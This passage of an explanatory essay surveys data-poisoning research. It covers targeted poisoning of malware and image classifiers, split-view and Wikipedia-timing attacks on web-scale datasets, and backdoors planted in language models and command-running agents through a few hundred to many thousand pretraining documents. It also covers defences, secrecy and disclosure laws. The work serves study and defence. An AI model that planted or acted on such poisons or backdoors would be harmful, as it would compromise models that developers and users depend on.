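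Attackers with few apps were also far too optimistic about their poisons. One reason, as with SpamBayes, is probably that the poisons made up a larger share of the attacker's collection than of the real training set. Fifty poisons are 0.6% of a collection of 8,514 apps but only 0.06% of the real training set. But the attacker with 43,865 fresh apps was too cautious and held back poisons that would have worked.

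### Why a poison depends on the examples around it

In the two-feature mail filter, adding the newsletter at (7, 4) got the message at (7, 5) through because the only nearby spam was at (7, 3). Suppose the owner also had a spam message at (7, 6) that the spammer didn't know about. No straight line can now classify every message correctly. Logistic regression misclassifies the newsletter as spam, and (7, 5) stays blocked.

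StingRay's poisons are slightly altered copies of ordinary examples. Suciu and colleagues argue that a poison works better when the original is also in the training data, because both then support the same label. The poison may therefore work less well if the attacker alters an example that the target model wasn't trained on.

They use this to explain an odd result from a similar test on a CIFAR-10 image classifier. An attacker with 40,000 of the training images and 5,000 new ones succeeded 69% of the time, but with 10,000 new ones the success rate fell to 62%. The attacker with more new images was more likely to pick one as a starting point. The explanation is plausible, but with only 100 attacks in each test, a gap of seven points could easily be chance. So could the differences from the other rates, which were 70% with all 50,000 training images and 68% with 35,000.

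The image test also gave the attacker unusual control. The researchers fed the poisons to an already trained network in batches of 32 images and chose the share of poison in each batch (an eighth, half or all) that worked best. When poisons make up so much of a batch, their effect depends less on the other training data, which may be why the attacker's knowledge mattered so little.

### Hiding features

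Hiding 40% of Drebin's features from the attacker lowered the attack's success rate from 50% to 12%, while hiding 90% of the training apps lowered it only to 27%. Suciu and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's surrogate model, which copies the detector very inaccurately when many of the features are missing.

A further reason may be that a linear detector adds up the weights of all an app's features, including those the attacker doesn't know. Suppose the malicious app scores 5, where anything above zero counts as malware, and 2 of the 5 points come from unknown features. On the surrogate the app scores 3, and the attacker stops once the poisons have lowered this to −0.5. On the real detector, the unknown features still add 2 points, so the app scores 1.5 and is flagged. An attacker with few training apps doesn't have this problem, because they can see and copy every feature of the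 malicious app.

For poisoning, the Drebin results support Šrndić and Laskov's view that knowledge of the features matters most. But keeping PDFrate's features secret did little to protect it, and Suciu and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to change secret features indirectly or find substitutes for them. Hiding features also did little to protect the image classifier. The attack still succeeded 63% of the time when the attacker's images lacked 39% of the pixels, and 71% of the time when they lacked 66%.

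An operator can also use features that attackers can't change. When an attacker with all the training data could change only the features from an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, the success rate against Drebin fell from 50% to 32%. It was 16% when the attacker had a tenth of the data and 12% when the attacker had a hundredth. The difference was larger for a model that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. Attackers succeeded 63% of the time when they could influence many of its features and 5% when they could influence only a few. Unlike secrecy, this protection still works if someone leaks the list of features.

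### Poisoning images for an unknown network

Later research on targeted poisoning has mostly used image classifiers. It often assumes transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network someone else has trained, keeps it fixed, and trains only a new final layer. The fixed part turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its features. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes an attacker who knows this network and its parameters but has none of the training data. The attacker slightly alters a picture of one class so that its features almost match those of a chosen picture from another class. People still label the altered picture correctly, but a final layer trained on it learns to give the chosen picture the same label. This worked every time in a test with dogs and fish, so an attacker with the parameters could succeed without the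 training data.

The attack works less well when the attacker doesn't know the network, because two pictures with similar internal features in one network may have very different features in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) therefore introduces Convex Polytope, an attack that surrounds the chosen picture's features with those of several poisons. If the network's final layer computes a weighted sum, a picture whose features are a weighted average of the poisons' features gets the same weighted average of their scores. So if every poison scores above zero for the class "ship", that picture does too. The attack succeeded more than half the time with 1% of the training set poisoned and no access to the target network's architecture or outputs. In some of the tests, the attacker didn't have the training data either. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) moves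 the chosen picture from the edge of the surrounded region to its centre, so that it is more likely to stay inside when the target network's features differ from the surrogate's.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested these methods under equal conditions. The attacker could poison 25 of 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, or 250 images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. The table shows how often the model gave the chosen picture the attacker's intended wrong answer.

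| Attack | CIFAR-10, network known | CIFAR-10, network unknown | TinyImageNet, network known | TinyImageNet, network unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching features (*Poison Frogs*) | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

The best attack's success rate was about 77 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 90 points lower on TinyImageNet when the attacker didn't know the network. The surrogate and the target had learned their internal features from the same images, so sharing that data did little to help an attacker with the wrong architecture. The benchmark didn't vary how much of the training data the attacker knew, so it didn't measure how much less effective the attack would have been without that knowledge.

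These attackers also have to know exactly which picture they want the model to misclassify, much as the focused attacker has to know the expected email. The feature-matching attack succeeded 92% of the time in its original test setting, but 7% of the time when the researchers mirrored the chosen picture after the attacker had made the poisons. Someone who wants a camera to overlook a particular car can't know in advance exactly what the photograph will look like. Two ordinary training practices, using a standard algorithm and randomly flipping or cropping the pictures, together cut the feature-matching attack's success from 92% to 51% and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 19%.

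### Predicting which inputs are easy to poison

An attacker who has the training data can also use it to choose an easy target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows the data, the architecture and the training method. The researchers used gradient matching, which makes poisons that change the network during training in the same direction as the chosen picture would if it had the wrong label. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, they tried to make the network misclassify 100 pictures of planes as each of the nine other classes. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average, but it worked in every trial for 59% of the combinations of picture and wrong class, and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

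One study found that training runs without poison can partly predict which pictures are vulnerable. The researchers trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each picture was classified correctly over the 40 passes through the data. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 plane pictures that were most consistently classified correctly, compared with 94% on the 50 that were least consistently classified correctly. The finished network's confidence was a poor predictor of vulnerability.

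The method is best at identifying extreme cases. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, consistency correlated only weakly with the attack's success (−0.14). Some of the most vulnerable pictures may have needed little or no poison, since the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations. On TinyImageNet the method didn't work reliably, and in one test the pictures with the least consistent answers were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues intend the ranking for defenders, who could give the most vulnerable inputs extra checks, but an attacker with the training data could calculate it just as easily.

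### Removing the poison

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It trains a small filter with and without each new message, and rejects the message if it causes many more errors on a set of known mail. In a preliminary test, it caught every dictionary message and rejected no ordinary spam. It couldn't recognise focused messages, because they target one future message and hardly affect the known mail. Another defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to the scores messages were receiving. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder during a dictionary attack, but moved almost all spam to "unsure".

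Before releasing any poison, StingRay's attacker checks it for the harm that RONI measures. RONI reversed none of 97 successful attacks on the Drebin copy, and using it on the image classifier would have required training over 50,000 networks. Suciu and colleagues then built a version of RONI that measures each example's effect on the misclassified app. It reversed 15% of the attacks, but it helps only after someone has discovered the mistake. A third defence, Micromodels, trains separate classifiers on data from different periods and uses their votes to flag suspicious examples. On Android apps it rejected the entire training set. On the data breach model it reversed 55% of the attacks but reduced the model's performance by 9%.

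Stronger regularisation may also help. Demontis and colleagues found that it made models less vulnerable to both evasion and poisoning meant to lower overall accuracy. Suciu and colleagues think it can weaken the effect of individual poisoned examples, but point out that an attacker can respond by adding more.

Other defences look for examples whose labels don't fit their internal features. Deep k-NN, for example, removes a training picture if its label disagrees with those of its nearest neighbours. *Bullseye Polytope* cites a study in which Deep k-NN worked better against the feature-matching attack than the alternatives tested. But the Bullseye attack generally survived milder settings of such filters better than Convex Polytope did, and stricter settings remove more clean pictures. *SAGE* (2026) cleans training data by comparing it with examples that the developer has verified. It addresses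 feature matching, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, which all use correctly labelled poisons that a check for wrong labels would miss.

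## Poisoning data that will be collected from the web

Getting a chosen picture or document into the training data of a large model is harder than emailing the owner of a spam filter. In most poisoning experiments, the researchers skip this step by adding the poisons to the training set themselves. An outsider would have to know which web pages the developers will copy, and sometimes also when. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that this information was public or easy to work out for ten popular image datasets and for Wikipedia.

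### Buying addresses on a published list

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the publishers of many image datasets release only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and every user downloads the images themselves. The user gets whatever is at those addresses on the day of the download, which may differ from what the publisher saw when making the list. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning.

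The attack uses expired domain names. A website's owner rents its name, and when the owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put a different picture at the old address. The attacker can't change the captions but can read them in the list, and so knows which caption each new picture will have.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in the ten datasets. The table shows six of the datasets. The last two columns give lower limits.

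| Dataset (year of release) | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

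An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year at July 2023 prices. Older lists generally contained more dead addresses, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000.

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To find out how many do, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests for a year, answering each with an error message. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests to the domains. They also looked for signs of an earlier attack of this kind on CC-3M or LAION-400M and found none.

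The researchers tested the effect of poisoning by altering a private copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it to match pictures with text. For a target label such as "apple", they chose 1,000 pictures that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains for sale, then replaced them all with copies of one unrelated photo. The model gave the photo the target label in six of ten cases. In a similar test, they paired harmless photos with captions that the dataset marks as unsafe, and a widely used safety filter then blocked nine of the ten photos. Each case took 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, but the researchers trained only one model, on data that contained the poisons for all 20 cases.

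This attacker needs the public list to decide which domains to buy, but doesn't need to see the other pictures. StingRay's attacker, by contrast, did better with a copy of the detector's training apps.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Developers get Wikipedia's text from complete snapshots, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month for the English edition, because it forbids them to copy the live site. If a malicious edit is online when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, so an edit made at a random time has little chance of reaching a training set. Carlini and colleagues use the term frontrunning for an attack that makes the edit just before the program reaches the article.

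The program took nearly a day to copy the English Wikipedia, but it copied the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. The researchers could usually use public records of earlier snapshots to predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. Since they could only estimate the true copying times, they assumed that an attacker's edit would be within an hour of the right moment on average. About 32% of the edits that volunteers reverted in 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history had stayed up for more than an hour.

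An attacker has to edit shortly before the snapshot, so that there is little time for the change to be reverted, but not so late that the snapshot misses it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that with the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. They calculated this from past edits and made none of their own. They also describe the figure as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison, but concede that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who edited on that scale, so it is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit succeeds. They estimate that 22 of 35 other language editions were easier to poison than the English one, with up to 25.3% of malicious edits reaching the snapshot, mainly because the snapshot program copies smaller editions faster and more predictably.

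### Checksums and snapshot timing

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. (Šrndić and Laskov used such fingerprints to identify PDFrate's training files.) The publisher adds each picture's checksum to the list, and the download program discards any picture that no longer matches its checksum. This stops anyone from swapping a picture later, but doesn't help if the picture was already malicious when the publisher made the list.

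Checksums also reject harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. A strict check would therefore discard the other 1.8 million, presumably almost all of them harmless. Perceptual fingerprints, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a malicious picture to match the original's fingerprint.

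After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six of the ten datasets added checksums. The researchers also added an optional check to the program that most people used to download such datasets. Checksums only help if people use them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them. LAION-400M's publishers made the check optional, which Carlini and colleagues say was because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the study had no checksums.

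For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. An attacker would then have to keep an edit online for much longer. Since vandalism took 2.5 hours on average to detect, they estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles. Wikipedia could instead hold back each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Volunteers caught 50% of the vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the amount that survives to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Neither change would stop an edit that looks reasonable to the editors. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots.

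These remedies don't work for Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for language models. It has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors who look for vandalism.

### The study with 250 documents

A language model's training text is so large that an attacker can probably plant only a tiny part of it. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share hardly matters. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The backdoor was meant to make the model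 produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

Each poisoned document consisted of a piece of ordinary text, the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training text of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount of text to separate the effects of model size and data size. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

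They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

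The attacker didn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data. One likely reason is that no other document contained the trigger phrase. In the SpamBayes example, extra mail diluted the attack on a company's name because the name also occurred in legitimate messages. By the same formula, an invented word that occurs only in the attacker's messages scores 1 however much other mail there is. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models may make up for the dilution because they learn from fewer examples. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also worked when they kept the model the same size and changed only the amount of clean text.

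The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers planted a switch from English to German. They tested this by continuing to train an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. They found the same in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, 50 to 90 poisoned ones were enough at each size to make the switch work more than 80% of the time.

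### Getting past the filters

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. Anthropic argues in its account of the study that the attacker's main difficulty is getting material included, and that anyone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of inclusion for comments posted on other people's websites. They chose comments because a source like Wikipedia makes up only a small part of modern training data, 0.067% of the documents in the collection Dolma 3. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The program that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted. Dolma 3's filters, which remove pages that are badly formed, not in English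 or of low quality, then let 5.5% of the remaining pages through. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages and didn't post anything on real websites. The true chance may be lower because many sites block automated posts, and it may also vary with how strict a developer's filters are. Advertisements don't work for this kind of poisoning because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load.

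The 190,000 figure also combines results for two very different kinds of text. The inserted comments were readable questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged over 1,000 tokens and contained a lot of gibberish, which a quality filter might be more likely to catch. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims they had planted.

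Developers who publish their sources and filters make it easier for an attacker to test a text in advance. Graf and colleagues mention this risk but didn't measure how much the published information would help an attacker. They suggest that developers could filter comments separately from the rest of a page, or remove them.

### Later training and more harmful behaviour

A poison that gets into the data may still lose its effect, because developers keep training a model after it has learned from web text. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. When they then taught the 6.9-billion-parameter model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. But that training directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor might not do the same. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether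 the gibberish backdoor would survive the full training of a commercial assistant.

Graf and colleagues used poisoned training data to give language models opinions, such as a preference for one car maker over another. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the difference to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the difference fell from 18.6 points to 7.4, so the larger model lost more of the effect.

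Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a much more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a computer to carry out tasks. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command the attacker chose. The table shows how often, after all the clean training, an agent issued that command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

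| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in ordinary requests | Rare trigger that the attacker has to insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Unpoisoned agents never issued the command, and poisoned ones almost never did so without the trigger. The attacker knew nothing about the model, the clean data or the later training. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the rise in the attack's success shows that larger models were more vulnerable to the same amount of poison, at least up to 4 billion parameters.

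This backdoor took far more than 250 documents. In this experiment, 0.1% of the text is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests, again counting 32 attempts at each. Hu and colleagues tested 2,500 documents on only one model and with only the rare trigger, which was the weaker one. Even so, the result suggests that the number of documents an attacker needs depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to learn. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before it runs them, since a filter can't be relied on to catch every poisoned document.

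Nobody has published a comparable test on a model as large as today's leading ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Some newer research on how poisoning scales also tests simple effects, such as gibberish and a switch from English to French in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026).

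### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, opponents of AI started a project called Poison Fountain, which aims to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect text that will damage the companies' models. Futurism reported that, according to a source of the technology news site *The Register*, the project's members work for major US AI companies. There are no measurements of how much of the project's text has reached a training set, or of whether it has made any model worse.

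The 250-document study is weak evidence that a project like Poison Fountain could succeed. The study's poisoned models wrote normally unless the prompt contained the trigger phrase, whereas Poison Fountain is meant to damage models in general use. Carlini and colleagues note that neural networks tolerate large amounts of random error in their training data. Text planted to make a model worse at ordinary tasks would also have to compete with all the good text about the same subjects, which a made-up trigger phrase doesn't have to do.

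A false web page can affect a chatbot's answers even if the model wasn't trained on it. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a web page that falsely ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Developers don't normally retrain a large model that quickly, so the chatbots had probably found the page through a live web search.

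## Whether withholding training data protects a model

Secrecy would not have stopped the attackers who planted backdoors in web text, since they didn't need to know the rest of the training data. It is more promising against evasion, because an attacker without the real data usually gets a less accurate surrogate model. The attackers who targeted PDFrate did somewhat worse without the data and could no longer predict the scores it would give their files. These disadvantages matter most when the attacker gets no feedback. In an example from Suya and colleagues, a malware writer can send a file to a victim but can't query the victim's detector.

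### Training data as a key

Cryptographers have long distrusted this kind of protection. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy obtains its design. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily replace, should need to be secret. Designers who follow this principle can publish their ciphers and let others look for weaknesses.

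Training data could in theory serve as a secret, like an encryption key, but it is poorly suited to that role. A 128-bit key with one wrong bit normally turns the message into gibberish, so a near miss is useless. With training data, a surrogate model trained on roughly similar examples can be almost as useful to an attacker as one trained on the originals, and anyone can collect photographs of common subjects such as cats. Leaked data is also harder to replace. A developer can replace a stolen key in seconds, but replacing training data means gathering and labelling a new collection and retraining the model. If the new collection comes from the same source, it will probably have the same artefacts as the old one.

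One defender added secret altered examples to an image dataset. These are closer to a real key because a developer can generate a new set without collecting new pictures, although the model still needs retraining.

Kerckhoffs's principle implies that a hospital should test its model against an attacker who has the training scans. The principle doesn't require anyone to publish their data, and the hospital has good reasons unrelated to adversarial examples to keep its scans private.

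### What outsiders find in open data

Withholding training data also prevents outsiders from finding and reporting problems in it. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, point to the researchers who found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. The public knows about the material only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. (Rashkovich works for an advocacy group that supports disclosure in court.) Outside researchers likewise found the telltale words in SNLI because that dataset was public.

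Open training data also lets researchers check for contamination, which is when test questions appear in the training data. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 200 of them were in the training data. A model that has memorised those 200 and can answer 60% of the others will score 68%, and nobody can tell from the score alone that it is inflated. Someone with the training data can find the 200 questions and exclude them, which corrects the score to 60%.

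Poison is harder to find, but an outsider with the training text could at least search for an odd phrase that is repeatedly followed by gibberish. Publishing the data can also help a poisoner, who needs to know where developers get it. If developers publish a fixed copy after training, inspectors can examine it, and it is too late for anyone to poison that model. The next model is still exposed if the developer goes back to the same websites, so a public list of addresses needs checksums.

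### A game with one secret

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) uses game theory to quantify the value of keeping secret whether a defender has hardened a model against adversarial examples, for instance by adversarial training. The attacker can't query the target model and must choose whether to build the attack on a hardened or an ordinary surrogate.

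The researchers assembled 181 image classifiers, used 18 of them as surrogates and attacked the rest with nine methods. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and up to 4 on ImageNet. The table gives the targets' error rates, averaged over the nine attacks. The hardened surrogate has medium robustness.

| Target | No attack | Ordinary surrogate | Hardened surrogate |
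|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, hardened | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

On average, attackers did better when their surrogate was of the same kind as the target, so they would like to know which kind it is. To work out what that knowledge is worth, Fenaux and colleagues compared two games. In one, both sides choose at the same time. In the other, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. These are the error rates for one attack, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet:

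| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the attacker sees the choice, the defender should harden the model and accept an error rate of 36.41%. If the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an ordinary model. Let *q* be the probability of doing so. The best *q* leaves the attacker with nothing to gain from either surrogate:

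58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*).

This gives *q* ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker picks. Secrecy is therefore worth 0.34 percentage points.

Disclosure raised the target's error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet, or about nine of the 5,000 test images. Against VNI-FGSM, the attacker's best method on CIFAR-10, a hardened target made fewer errors than an unhardened one whichever surrogate the attacker used, so an attacker could work out the defender's choice without being told.

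Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding the defence helps and that even a minor disclosure can do damage, but their results support this only weakly. In their second game, the defender has to commit to one kind of model. The defender could follow Kerckhoffs's arrangement, in which the method is public and a random key is secret. It would announce that it picks an ordinary model 21.5% of the time but keep the actual draw secret, and its error rate would still be 36.07%.

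Secrecy protects a model more when the attacker guesses badly. An attacker who used an ordinary surrogate against a hardened ImageNet model would cause 30.01% errors instead of 36.41%. On CIFAR-10, the same mistake with the same attack would lower the error rate by almost 14 percentage points. According to Fenaux and colleagues, most published tests of transfer attacks have used ordinary surrogates against hardened models, and so underestimate the danger to those models.

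These results don't measure how much hiding training data protects a model. Fenaux and colleagues assume that the attacker has the data, because it usually comes from public sources, and they trained their surrogate and target models on the same two datasets. They varied only what the attacker knew about the defence. They present the result as a sign of a general conflict between transparency and security, but revealing a dataset could weaken security much more or much less than revealing a defence.

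### How training data leaks from a model

A developer who withholds the training data still has to release the model in some form, and the model's answers contain traces of that data.

Membership inference tests whether a particular example was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, so an unusually low loss suggests membership. Some examples are easy for any model, so a careful attacker trains reference models with and without the example for comparison. Suppose 40 of 100 reference models trained with a certain picture have a loss on it as low as the target's, but only 4 of 100 trained without it do. A loss that low is then ten times as likely if the target trained on the picture. If the attacker already believed that the developer had used half of the archive containing the picture, the probability of membership rises from 50% to 91%.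 If the attacker expected only one candidate in 100 to be a training example, it rises from 1% to about 9%, and most positive results will be wrong.

Membership inference is an indirect method for an evasion attacker. It takes a lot of data like the target's to train good reference models, and an attacker with that much data could train a decent surrogate directly. Membership inference is more obviously a threat to privacy, for example when the training data come from patients at a particular clinic.

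Training-data extraction makes a generative model repeat its training text. It differs from model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model through its answers, as Papernot and colleagues did. The attacker gives the model the opening of a document, or lets it write freely many thousands of times, and looks for passages too long and specific to be coincidence. Text that occurs many times in the training data is the most likely to come out. The recovered fragments are a biased sample, so they are a poor basis for counting how often a word goes with a label. The method does not apply to a classifier that returns only "spam" or "legitimate", because such a classifier does not generate text.

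Inversion reconstructs a typical member of a class as the model represents it. The attacker starts with a blank or random input and changes it step by step to raise the score for that class. In the mail filter, this produces messages with ever more links and fewer words. Such messages don't resemble real spam, so practical methods also penalise unnatural inputs or, for images, search only among the outputs of an image generator. The result is usually a blend of the class, and it resembles a real training example only when the examples are all alike, as with many photographs of one face. But a blend can be enough for evasion. In the mail filter, the search moves towards shorter messages, which reveals that the model treats short messages as spam, the artefact a spammer would want to find.

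Suya and colleagues suggest that attackers who have some data and a public pre-trained model could use advances in inversion and model extraction to strengthen black-box attacks, and they call for research on the combination. Data can also leak without these methods, as it did when PDFrate's developers published their list of fingerprints.

### Training-data summaries in Europe and California

Two laws now limit how much some developers can withhold. The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Providers must name and link to large public datasets, those that make up more than 3% of all the public data used for one type of content, such as text or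 images. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped themselves, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Much of the rest is deliberately vague to protect trade secrets. Providers report the size of the text collection, for example, only as one of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to identify individual works or reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources, and they need to name private datasets from third parties only if these are already publicly known.

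The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives providers of older models until 2 August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Recent amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but those rules don't include the summaries. In late August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it contacted more than 30 companies that had not published a summary, and also asked developers of advanced models about safety. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives "more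 than thirty" as the total for both subjects.

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI made available to the public there. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), requires a "high-level summary" of the training data under twelve headings, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a general range is enough), the types of labels, any cleaning, and the dates of collection. In practice, these summaries can be very broad. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

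Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to block California's AI disclosure law. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI argues that the law compels speech, destroys the value of trade secrets by requiring disclosure, and is too vague. None of these arguments concerns attacks on the model. A federal judge refused to block the law temporarily in March 2026 and, in the passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), treated the training-data summaries as information that helps customers choose between products. The appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remained in force.

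Most of the attackers in the studies above would learn nothing from the disclosures either law requires, because spam filters, malware detectors and ordinary image classifiers are neither general-purpose nor generative models. California also exempts generative systems whose sole purpose is security, such as those that detect security incidents, as Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) points out. Even developers covered by the laws don't have to publish the labelled examples an attacker could use to train a surrogate.

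The European summary would help somewhat in predicting a language model's errors. Its list of large public datasets would give researchers a better stand-in for the training text than C4 alone, but without the proportions, researchers probably still couldn't reliably rank tasks by how common they are.

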